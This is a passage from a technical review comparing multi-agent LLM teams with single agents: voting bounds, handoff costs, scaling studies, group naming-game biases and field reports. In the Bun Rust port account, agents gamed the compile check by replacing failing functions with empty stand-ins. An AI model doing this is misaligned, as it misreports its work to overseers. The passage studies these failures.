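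Liu and colleagues also prove that g cannot exceed one half for trees that pass on only a yes or no. If a single agent's returns are at least that good, no fan-in gives the team this kind of advantage. The calculation applies only while signals are weak. Once the tree nears its ceiling, more workers add almost nothing, and a single agent whose accuracy is still rising can catch up.

Their only experiment was a computer simulation of the model itself. They set b to 5, φ to 0.6 and the workers' signal to 0.05, then varied ρ from 0 to 0.8 in trees of 10 and 30 levels. The results followed the formulas closely, and growth changed to decline near ρ = 0.24, where α equals 1. The simulation was a useful check on the algebra, but it included no language models and did not test the equal-budget condition. The researchers considered earlier equal-budget experiments consistent with the theory but did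 not estimate its parameters from them.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, give a condition that does not require weak signals. They compare a majority vote among N calls with one call that may reason N times as long. For large N, the vote is better if its error floor from shared failures is lower than the error rate that remains however long one agent thinks. Knowing ρ does not determine the vote's floor, but it does limit how high the floor can be. If each call is wrong with probability e, which must be below one half, the floor is at most

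ρe(1−e) / (ρe(1−e) + (½−e)²)

With an error rate of 5.5% and a ρ of 0.12, the limit is 3.1%. If longer reasoning cannot bring a single agent's error rate below 3.1%, a large enough vote will do better. This condition is more practical than the one for trees, because a designer can measure e and ρ from repeated answers to a set of questions. However, it depends on the average over those questions, so it may be a poor guide to rare ones.

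### Long contexts against handoffs

In the comparisons so far, every worker answers the same question. Dividing a task into different parts can also help because each agent starts with a short context. In their main result, Anchan and Sen weigh this benefit against the information lost when one agent hands over to the next.

The measure of reliability is log-loss, which is −ln of the probability of success. Log-losses at separate steps add up, and a small log-loss is nearly equal to the probability of failure. Suppose a single agent's log-loss rises by A with each step of history it carries. A fresh agent carries only a handoff note, which adds R to its log-loss, and each handoff loses information worth h.

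At step i, the single agent carries i − 1 earlier steps, so its log-loss is A(i−1) − R higher than a fresh agent's. Averaged over all steps after the first, the difference is As/2 − R for a task of s steps. Giving every step to a fresh agent is therefore better when this average exceeds h:

s > 2(h + R)/A

Anchan and Sen illustrate this with a ledger in which each transaction adds 400 tokens to the context. With A at 0.002, R at 0.0015 and h at 0.02, one agent should handle ledgers of up to 21 transactions, and fresh agents do better on longer ones.

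Handing over after every step is not usually the best division, however. If each agent does m steps, the history it builds up costs an average of about Am/2 per step, and the handoffs cost h/m per step. The sum is smallest when

m = √(2h/A)

which is about 4.5 transactions in this example. The formula offers one explanation for Santos's tentative finding that two intermediate divisions of the tax task did slightly better than the finest one.

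If accuracy does not depend on context length, A is zero and dividing the task only adds handoff losses. If accuracy falls at first and then levels off as the context grows, whether dividing helps depends on the total loss that a fresh agent avoids over all its steps, not the loss it avoids on one of them. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, agents with one step each never beat a single agent, but agents with two steps each do so on every task of 28 steps or more.

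In the model, very long tasks also require extremely reliable handoffs. With one agent per step, handoffs alone limit the chance of success to e^(−(s−1)h). For a 95% chance of completing a million steps, h has to be below about 5 in 100 million, however well the agents vote. The Towers of Hanoi run could meet this requirement because each message contained the complete position of the disks. A prose summary of a business negotiation or of a half-written program would very likely have a much higher h.

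Anchan and Sen tested their model on ledgers, using the open language model gpt-oss-20b. Some transactions referred to earlier ones only by number, so an agent had to find the amount in its context or in the handoff note. The researchers ran 100 ledgers at each of three lengths, either with one agent throughout or with a fresh agent after every five transactions. The single agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7% with under 2,000 tokens of context to 71% with over 36,000.

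The table gives the share of ledgers on which every transaction except percentage fees changed the balance correctly and every note carried the balance forward. The predictions use error rates from the single agent's runs and from separate tests of handoffs.

| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Fresh agents, predicted | Fresh agents, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
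| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The final balance, which also depends on the fees, was exactly right on 49%, 4% and 0% of the single agent's ledgers and on 64%, 18% and 10% of the divided system's. This is good evidence that fresh contexts can help when each step depends on accumulated history. But they may achieve little without votes or checks, since the divided system still failed on 90% of the longest ledgers.

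The experiment is weaker evidence for the crossover formula. The predicted crossover was at 10 transactions, but the shortest ledgers had 20, so no run tested the lengths at which a single agent should do better. The estimated handoff loss was 0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.18, so it may well have been zero. Anchan and Sen also settled the details of their analysis after all the runs had finished, which makes the close match less impressive than a match to a prediction fixed in advance.

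The budgets were equal for each step but did not cover handoff notes, and on the 20-transaction ledgers the divided system generated about twice as many tokens as the single agent. On the longest ledgers the two generated about the same number, but the single agent reread its growing history at every step, so it processed about 2 million input tokens per ledger, compared with 200,000 for the divided system. Dividing a long task can therefore save tokens despite the added messages, at least when the system would otherwise reprocess the whole history at every call.

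How much a long context hurts performance also depends on what counts as a failure. In an earlier test, Anchan and Sen placed up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The same model's rate of wrong answers stayed around 5%, but the share of responses without the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%. A simple format check could catch those failures, and repeating the instruction next to the question might prevent many of them, both with less compute than a team of agents would use.

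### Serial work and the limits on speed

Designers also divide work to finish it sooner. Amdahl's law, a standard result about computers with several processors, limits how much time this can save. If a share w of the work can run in parallel and the rest must run in sequence, n workers can speed up the task by at most

1 / ((1−w) + w/n)

If half the work must be done in sequence, even unlimited workers can only double the speed. If 5% must be done in sequence, the limit is a factor of 20. In the Towers of Hanoi run, only the votes within a step could be done in parallel.

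In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested the law on teams of one to five coding agents. Each job had 20 subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on others. Each team consisted of copies of a single model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

When the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance, the jobs with the most independent subtasks sped up the most, as the law predicts. For these jobs, w was 0.9 and the typical speedup was about 2.2, while the law's maximum ranges from 1.8 to 3.6 depending on team size. On mostly sequential jobs, teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent on average, for a speedup of only 1.13.

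In a second experiment, the agents had to agree on who would do what. The median speedup fell from 1.36 to 0.88, so the typical team was slower than a single agent. Agents overwrote each other's files, started subtasks before the work they depended on was finished, and spent whole rounds sending messages without completing anything. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger teams sent more messages and used more tokens but were no faster.

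The one advantage of letting agents choose their own subtasks was that faster agents could take over work that a slow one would have held up. This cut the average agent's typical wait for the slowest member of its team from 2.6 seconds per round to 1.4, but the saving was too small to make up for the other delays.

Mieczkowski and colleagues present the two experiments as a comparison between central and decentralised coordination. In the central case, the researchers assigned the tasks themselves, which used no tokens, took no time and introduced no mistakes. An agent that had to work out the plan would do worse on all three counts, so the experiments probably overstate the advantage of central coordination. They are stronger evidence that a good plan made in advance greatly reduces the need for coordination. MAKER also benefited from such a plan.

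Amdahl's law leaves out the time that agents spend combining results. Suppose a job takes 1,000 minutes of work that can be divided freely, and the central agent of a star needs one minute to read each report. With n workers, the job takes 1000/n + n minutes. The fastest team has about 32 workers and finishes in about 63 minutes, and adding more workers makes the job slower. A six-level tree with a fan-in of 3 has 729 workers and finishes in about 19 minutes, because the combining agents at each level read in parallel. A tree can therefore be worth using for speed even when all the reports in a star would fit into the central agent's context window, provided that messages are reliable enough to pass through six levels.

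## Experiments that compare teams with single agents at equal cost

In an equal-budget comparison, a team and a single agent may spend the same total compute, so any advantage of the team has to come from how it divides and combines the work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to run such a comparison on a large scale. The version they posted in December 2025 covers 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, a set of tasks and a way of organising agents. A later version covers 260, and a journal published the study in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026). (Yubin Kim is the first author here. A different Kim led the study of correlated errors on public leaderboards.)

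### Five ways to organise the agents

The baseline was a single agent. In an independent team, three agents worked separately and a final step merged their results. In a centralised team, an orchestrator gave work to three agents and reviewed what they returned. In a decentralised team, three agents debated with one another. A hybrid team had an orchestrator, but its agents could also exchange some messages directly.

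The first version tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks. Finance-Agent contains questions for a junior financial analyst, and BrowseComp-Plus requires agents to combine information from many web pages. WorkBench covers office tasks such as managing email and calendars. In PlanCraft, agents plan how to craft objects in Minecraft. The later version adds repairs to real software from SWE-bench Verified and command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench. It uses only 20 tasks from each of these two sets, but 50 to 100 from each of the other four.

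Prompts and tools stayed the same across arrangements. The table gives the single agent's average score and the relative change for three kinds of team.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −41% |

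The 81% gain on financial analysis is an increase from 34.9% to 63.1% of questions answered correctly. Kim and colleagues attribute it to how well the questions divide, since separate agents can study a company's revenue, costs and competitors. But agents that never communicated achieved about 20 of the 28 percentage points, so most of the gain came from merging several attempts, and coordination added the rest.

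In PlanCraft, each action changes the inventory that later actions depend on, and every kind of team did worse than one agent. The hybrid team's score fell least, by 39%. The independent team scored 17%, compared with 57% for the single agent. The dependence between actions doesn't explain this drop, because choosing at random among three attempts as good as the single agent's would have kept the score at 57%. Either each agent did worse because it had a smaller share of the budget, or the merging step ruined plans that would have worked. A designer could avoid the second problem by using one agent's plan unchanged.

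Teams did 3.5% worse than single agents on average across the four sets of tasks and all the team designs. This average is of little use to a designer because individual results ranged from 70% worse to 81% better.

### Whether the budgets were equal

Kim and colleagues report matching all the systems at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt, but other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with this.

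| Arrangement | Average success | Average turns | Success per token, relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 100% |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 63% |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 35% |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 32% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 20% |

The paper measures overhead as the extra turns a team takes compared with a single agent, and gives 58%, 263%, 285% and 515% for the four teams. The centralised team's success rate was almost the same as a single agent's, but its success per token was a third as high, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. For the hybrid team, the same calculation gives almost five times as many.

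The limit on steps per task also differed, at 10 for a single agent, 27 for a decentralised team and 45 for the agents in a centralised team. But according to another part of the paper, single agents received extra rounds to make up for working alone. The token budget may have covered only reasoning and not messages, in which case the comparison was not at equal cost.

If the teams had more computation available, their losses on planning are even stronger evidence against using them there, but their gain on financial analysis is weaker evidence for teamwork, because a single agent with 45 steps might have gained as much. Repeating the financial questions with such an agent would be a simple and valuable test.

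The researchers also fitted a formula for how turns grow with the number of agents n:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The formula predicts 157 turns for ten agents, more than twenty times what one agent needs. However, it was fitted to the averages of the five arrangements, which had at most four agents. The larger teams also tended to have more complicated communication, so the formula mixes the effects of size and design. It does not contradict the linear growth of messages in a plain star.

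They did try larger teams in a smaller experiment, with up to nine copies of two Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its best decentralised result with fewer agents, and its centralised teams improved little with more than five. Nine agents are far fewer than the hundreds or thousands that some proposals for dividing work would need.

### What error amplification measures

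The most widely quotable result of the study is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. The figures for hybrid and decentralised teams are 5.1 and 7.8. The first version defines error amplification as the team's probability of failure divided by the single agent's:

error amplification = E(team)/E(single agent)

This definition cannot produce a value of 17.2. The single agents failed on about 53% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would have a ratio of only 1.9. The average success rates give a ratio of about 1.2 for independent teams and 1.0 for centralised ones.

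In the later version, Kim and colleagues separate two measures. Task-level amplification compares how often systems fail. Trace-level amplification, which produces the large figures, is what they calculate from the tokens in execution traces, the records of what agents wrote and did. The 17-fold figure for independent teams is trace-level, so it does not mean that such a team is 17 times as likely to fail as one agent. Most of the errors amplified in the team's traces do not change whether the task succeeds.

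By contrast, some teams did better than single agents on a third measure, the rate of factual errors. Teams with an orchestrator or a debate made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, while independent teams made 4.6% more. An orchestrator helped most with keeping track of information. Agents in the baseline left out something established earlier at rates between 16% and 25%, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, at a rate of 12.4% compared with 1.8% for centralised teams.

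The comparison between 17.2 and 4.4 is reasonable evidence that reviewing work before combining it stops many errors from spreading. It does not separate the effect of review from the effects of the orchestrator's other tasks, such as dividing the work, and it gives no catch rate that a designer could use in the formulas for checks.

A lower figure for centralised teams on the trace-level measure cannot show that they carry less catastrophic risk, because the measure does not weigh errors by how much harm they could do. All six benchmarks score only whether the agents succeeded, so an agent could delete the wrong file, finish its task and still be scored as successful.

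### What changed between the versions

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts a system's score from the model's general ability, the number of agents and tools, the single agent's score on the same tasks, and measures of coordination such as overhead. Its cross-validated R², the share of the variation in scores that it explains for configurations left out of the fitting, was 0.513 with four sets of tasks and 0.373 with six. Replacing the general measure of ability with each model's average single-agent score raised the six-set figure to 0.413.

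The claims also became more modest. The first version calls the equation universal and reports an R² of 0.89 on held-out sets of tasks. In the later version, the researchers acknowledge that it is difficult to predict absolute scores on a new kind of task. Kim and colleagues' journal abstract describes the threshold for using teams as a practical selection rule, not a universal principle.

The main reason for caution is that the 260 configurations are not independent evidence. For example, every configuration on office tasks has the same 16 tools, so a claim about the number of tools rests on only six different sets of tasks. The later version repeats the statistical tests, adjusting for this clustering. The table gives the p-values, each of which is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if there were no real effect.

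| Effect on the score | Ordinary test | Test that allows for clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent's score | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Error amplification combined with the single agent's score | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Single agent's score combined with team size | 0.004 | 0.105 |
| Number of tools | below 0.001 | 0.172 |
| Efficiency of coordination combined with number of tools | 0.002 | 0.205 |

The first version's abstract led with the finding that coordination does the most harm on tasks with many tools. That finding no longer holds under the stricter test. The claim that errors do more damage when there are many tools had a p-value of 0.007 in the first version and 0.332 in the later one, even without adjusting for clustering.

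The table supports capability saturation less firmly than Kim and colleagues suggest when they conclude that it is their best supported result. Saturation means that adding agents helps less as the single agent's score rises. The term that measures this directly has a p-value of 0.105. The effect with a p-value of 0.004 means that systems score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, which would be true whether or not teams helped. The surviving error term offers some support for saturation, since it indicates that arrangements which amplify errors lose more when the single agent is already good.

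### The saturation threshold

If a single agent already scores above about 45%, adding agents will probably not help. This threshold is an upper limit, unlike the one for trees of votes, which is a minimum that a team must exceed to strengthen a weak signal.

In the first version, the researchers derived the threshold from their equation. The effect of adding agents has one part that does not depend on the single agent's score (coefficient 0.063) and one that becomes more negative as the score rises (coefficient −0.408). The two cancel when the score is 0.063/0.408 = 0.154 on a standardised scale, which the researchers convert to about 45%. The 0.063 coefficient was not statistically significant, so the threshold's exact position is very uncertain.

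The original four sets of tasks also provide little evidence about where the threshold lies. Teams gained most at a single-agent score of 35% and lost most at 57%, so any threshold between those values would fit about equally well. The task with the large losses was also the one whose steps had to happen in order, and four sets of tasks are too few to show whether this or saturation caused the losses.

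The two added benchmarks are a better test, because different models get very different scores on the same tasks. Kim and colleagues report that the rule was right for 94% of 16 combinations of a model and a benchmark, which means 15 of them. Their detailed scores cover 18 combinations. If a team counts as helping when the best of the four teams beats the single agent, the rule is right for 17, which is also 94%. (This counts a score of exactly 45% as above the threshold.)

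That way of scoring makes the rule look more accurate for weak models, because the best of four results on 20 tasks can easily beat the baseline by luck. In three of the nine combinations below the threshold, the best team solved only one more task than the single agent. If the average of the four teams has to beat the single agent, the rule is right in 15 of 18 cases, including all nine above the threshold but only six of the nine below it. The rule is therefore more reliable when it predicts that a team will not help than when it predicts that one will.

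Luck can also make saturation appear where there is none. If a single agent happens to do well on 20 tasks, its baseline is high and any team looks worse by comparison. The 95% intervals on these scores typically extend about 20 percentage points either way. But single-agent scores ranged from 5% to 80%, a spread much too wide for luck alone, so the general pattern is probably real even if the 45% figure is imprecise.

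The results on newer models were mixed. On web research, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3.0 Pro rose from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3.0 Flash from 34% to 48%, which fits the threshold. The equation had correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations of the original models, but it was wrong for all three newer ones. It predicted that a hybrid team would be best, but a centralised or decentralised team was best each time. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and designers should expect the single agent's score on any fixed set of tasks to keep rising past the threshold.

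### What the threshold means for weak agents

Weak agents will usually fall below the threshold, so they should gain the most from working in teams, and on software repairs they did. GPT-5 nano, the smallest OpenAI model tested, repaired 1 of 20 programs alone and 7 of 20 in a centralised or decentralised team. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model on these tasks, repaired 14 alone and between 6 and 11 in a team, depending on the team. Diyi Yang, senior author of another study, says in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when they work in pairs. That figure alone does not show how pairs compare with single agents at equal cost.

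However, teams did not always help when a single agent scored low. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5 nano completed 5 of 20 tasks alone and between 4 and 6 in teams. The larger gain on software repairs may also be partly due to unequal step limits, since finding and fixing a fault takes many steps and a single agent could take only ten.

The teams of weak agents also repaired far fewer programs than strong single agents did. No team of GPT-5 nano or Gemini 2.0 Flash repaired more than 8 of the 20 programs, while GPT-5 alone repaired 13 and Gemini 3 Flash alone repaired 16. For someone who wants to use weak agents because they are safer, this is the comparison that matters, and it shows a considerable loss of capability. The researchers did not measure safety, so we can't tell from these results whether the safety gain is worth that loss.

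In MAKER, by contrast, agents could not complete the million-step puzzle alone but were right more than 99% of the time on each step. The threshold is based only on the score on the whole task, so a designer also needs to know how accurate agents are on the parts. Dividing work is most promising when agents score low on the whole task but very high on the parts, and when someone already has a good plan for the division.

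Kim and colleagues did not supply such plans. They also used the same prompts for every model, and no team voted on every small step. Their results are good evidence about general-purpose teams that organise their own work, but much weaker evidence about a system designed around one task.

Another experiment tested a common plan in which a strong model directs cheap, weak workers. On web research, a GPT-5 orchestrator with GPT-5 nano workers scored 19%, compared with 34% when GPT-5 filled all the roles. A GPT-5 nano orchestrator with GPT-5 workers scored 21%. In all three model families, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than the reverse, by two to five points. These differences are small for 100 tasks, but they don't support the idea that a strong coordinator can make up for weak workers. Decentralised mixtures came closer to matching all-strong teams, and a debate between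 one GPT-5 and two copies of GPT-5 nano scored 51%, about the same as three copies of GPT-5.

### How the type of task changes the benefit

Fortuna and Bertalanič's *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (September 2026), which is broader than their earlier work on Fermi questions, uses a classification of group tasks that Ivan Steiner published in 1972. In a disjunctive task, the group succeeds if one member finds the answer and the others recognise it. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates so that their errors can cancel. A conjunctive task fails if any part of it fails.

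They collected about 68 million answers from 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters, in teams of up to 30 copies. The disjunctive tasks were five sets of mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. On grade-school mathematics, a single agent was right 34.3% of the time, and at least one of 30 agents was right 54.4% of the time. Yet increasing the number of voters from 2 to 30 raised the accuracy of the vote by only 0.3 percentage points. The gain was at most 1.3 points on any of the five sets.

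The paper includes a bound that explains why voting gains so little. Suppose an agent answers question k correctly with probability pₖ. On a question with two possible outcomes, an unlimited vote in effect rounds this probability to 1 or 0. The change is at most the smaller of pₖ and 1 − pₖ, which never exceeds 2pₖ(1−pₖ). Averaging over all the questions gives

|accuracy of an unlimited vote − p| ≤ 2p(1−p)(1−ρ)

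where p is the agents' average accuracy. If p is 40% and ρ is 0.78, the average in this study, voting can change accuracy by at most 10.6 points. The actual gains were only 11% to 21% of what the bound allows. Two models that reason before they answer had a lower correlation, and voting among 30 copies raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. The other models answered before explaining, as the prompt asked, and changed by a point at most.

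Letting agents read each other's answers and revise their own twice had a much larger effect. In teams of five, accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose from 34.1% to 61.9%. The gain was about the same with one partner (26.5 points) as with 29 (26.6 points). A single agent with five times the usual token budget gained 12.4 points.

This last comparison comes closest to an equal budget. Two agents that each answer three times produce six answers and use roughly as much compute as the single agent's fivefold budget, if reading adds little, and they gained twice as much. This result favors teams only if the partner caused the gain. Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test an agent that revises alone, and they think much of the improvement came from the chance to reason before committing to an answer. In their earlier Fermi study, agents that revised alone did about as well as agents that discussed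 their answers.

After discussion, teams of 30 were significantly less accurate than teams of five for six of the 13 models, and more accurate for three. Mixing models did not solve the problem on disjunctive tasks, where the most frequently chosen team of five different models reached 83.2% on held-out questions, while its best member reached 86.8% alone.

On Fermi questions, which are compensatory, thirty copies of one model again did little better than a single copy. But a mixture of five models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, had an average error of 1.45 orders of magnitude, compared with 1.80 for its best member. An earlier study by the same researchers found no clear advantage over the best member. The difference may come from the choice of models or from the scoring, which in the later study capped each error at three orders of magnitude. Some of the reference answers were also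 implausible, including one that gave a person 2 × 10⁹⁰ ancestors.

The study leaves for later work conjunctive tasks, which include long tasks where every step must be right. Its results apply most directly to the votes and estimates within a step.

### How group size changes what agents agree on

Teams can also behave in ways that none of their members would alone. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied this with a naming game in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. Two randomly chosen agents from a group each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, and nobody asks the group as a whole to agree.

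The researchers used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and eleven pairs of words that carry social meaning, such as "her" and "his". An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five encounters can be in 1,365 states. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word in every state, then used these probabilities to simulate groups too large to run directly. Tests with the models themselves closely matched the simulations.

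Groups of 24 agents sometimes amplified their members' individual preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes developed a preference when a single agent had none. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The four models started with nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", yet groups of Phi and QwQ agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

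The outcome also became more predictable as groups grew. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but its groups increasingly agreed on "African":

| Agents in the group | Share of agreements on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide which word wins. In a large group, these chance effects average out, and the result depends on how the model responds to its memories. A model might have no preference when its memory is empty but give up one word more readily than the other after a mismatch. That small difference would hardly show in a test of one agent, but it can decide the outcome over thousands of encounters. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A few groups never agreed, including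 large Llama groups choosing between "old" and "young".

Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment, by which they mean a mismatch between the group and its members, not a conflict with human values. The game has no right answer and rewards only agreement, so it cannot show how often groups would settle on something false or harmful. All the agents in a group were copies of one model, and any agent could meet any other. When agents also gave short reasons for their choices, groups still developed biases that grew with group size, but the researchers have not yet established whether such groups also reverse preferences.

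Independent votes between two options carry less of this risk. A large vote can amplify the agents' initial preference, as Condorcet's theorem implies, but it cannot create or reverse a preference if the agents neither see each other's choices nor remember earlier rounds. Agents that debate or negotiate lack this protection, so a designer who plans to run 1,000 of them should test groups of about that size. In the GPT-4o example, three agents would have shown only a mild tendency towards an outcome that was certain with 1,000.

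## What has been seen in deployed systems

Companies now run larger groups of agents on real work than most controlled experiments used. Reports of this work can show what is possible but seldom establish rates or causes, because people mostly write up notable projects and accidents and almost never give the same job to a single agent for comparison. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares 397 failure records from research papers with 1,196 from the code-sharing site GitHub. It interprets the differences between the two sets as reflecting which failures people notice, not how often failures happen.

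### The port of Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of the largest successes and the checks behind it. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Jarred Sumner wanted to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the kinds of memory errors found in Bun. Over 11 days in May 2026, he ran about 50 workflows, up to four at a time. Each was a loop that gave tasks to copies of Anthropic's model Claude. At the peak, about 64 copies worked at once. Sumner works for Anthropic, which also owns Bun, so he is not a neutral source.

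Sumner began by spending three hours with Claude on a guide to translating common patterns, then tried the method on three files. For each of the 1,448 files, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults and a fourth made corrections. The reviewers did not see the translating agent's reasoning and were instructed to assume that the code was wrong. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed. Finally, they worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain more than a million checks. The tests needed no changes to work on the Rust version because Bun's developers had written them in a third language. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed that none were skipped.

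The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 16 cents per line added. The agents read about 110 tokens for every token they wrote, but more than 90% of the tokens they read came from a cache and so cost less. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Nobody tested that estimate or tried the port with one agent at a time.

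Outside evidence suggests that the new Bun works. Willison (2026), a software blogger, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

By July, Sumner's team knew of 19 faults the port had introduced, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the translation put a necessary operation inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the feature worked in debug builds but failed for some users. Two reviewers that are copies of the model that wrote the code could easily both miss this kind of fault. Sumner gives examples of bugs the reviewers caught, but not their catch rate, and the 19 faults include only those found within about eight weeks.

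When Sumner asked the agents to make the code compile, they also replaced some failing functions with empty stand-ins, which satisfied the check without doing the work. He noticed, and told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and changed the loops when something went wrong, so the project also relied on a person with years of experience with the code.

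The port is strong evidence that many agents can complete a large job when an existing program defines the right behaviour and thorough tests can detect mistakes. It is weaker evidence for using weak agents, because Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, one of the strongest models of its time.

### When output outgrows review

Most projects don't have a million ready-made checks and rely more on people to review changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers used AI coding tools, not teams of weak agents, but the study shows what can happen to checking when producing work takes much less effort.

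| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. The company also had more developers, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

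The number of pull requests without human review grew more than the percentages show. If their share rose from 11% to 32% while the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier size, their number rose about ninefold.

This did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging an AI-written change. But these measures miss security holes, outages and code that becomes hard to maintain. He and colleagues treat the results as evidence against a sudden decline, not as proof that the automated reviews are as good as the human ones. They did not measure the automated reviewers' catch rate, which a designer would need to know.

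The study is better evidence about the growth in output than most field reports because it compares each developer's work before and after adopting AI, but developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. In the main estimate, AI use accounts for a 1.46-fold increase, and company-wide changes account for the rest of the doubling. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so other firms may see smaller gains.

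Public code shows a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", who appear to be people running many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30%. But people had reviewed only about half of this group's work in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, so agents cannot fully explain the low rate. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed without an explicit review.

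### Failures in recorded runs

Other researchers study the execution traces of agent teams. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri and colleagues sorted failures from seven multi-agent frameworks into 14 types and three broad categories. The shares below come from *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), and the descriptions are based on *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026).

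| Category | Examples | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | An agent departs from its task or role, or has no rule for when to stop | 41.8% |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent ignores another's message, restarts the conversation or drifts off the task | 36.9% |
| Verification | Nobody checks the result, or the check is wrong | 21.3% |

These shares come from just over 200 traces. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a set of 1,642 traces labelled by a language model, so the collection seems to have grown and the shares may have changed. The shares show how failures divide among categories, not how often systems fail. Better checks could prevent more than the 21% of failures attributed to verification, since a good check can also catch a mistake that began with a bad instruction or a lost message.

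Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not prevent all these failures, because even capable individuals fail in a badly designed organisation (quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, 2026). This is plausible, but records from 2025 cannot show which of these failures still occur with stronger models.

A problem labeled in a failed trace did not necessarily cause the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to its own agents' traces, including successful ones. With Gemini 3 Flash, needless repetition of steps appeared in 71% of successful traces and 59% of failed ones. Someone who looked only at the failed traces could easily have blamed repetition for many of the failures.

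The program that connects the agents can also fail. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter had stopped 45% of the runs in one public set of failed runs. The connecting program then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Adding more voters would not have helped, because the error occurred after the agents had finished.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) later extended the categories, sorting 3,211 failed runs into 26 detailed types within 11 larger groups. A random sample of 50 runs was enough to find all the groups but only about 81% of the types, and even samples of 2,000 runs occasionally missed a type. The rarest types included misreading a tool's output and refusing to revise a mistaken answer. A designer can therefore learn the common failures from a small pilot, but not the rare ones that may matter most to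 catastrophic risk.

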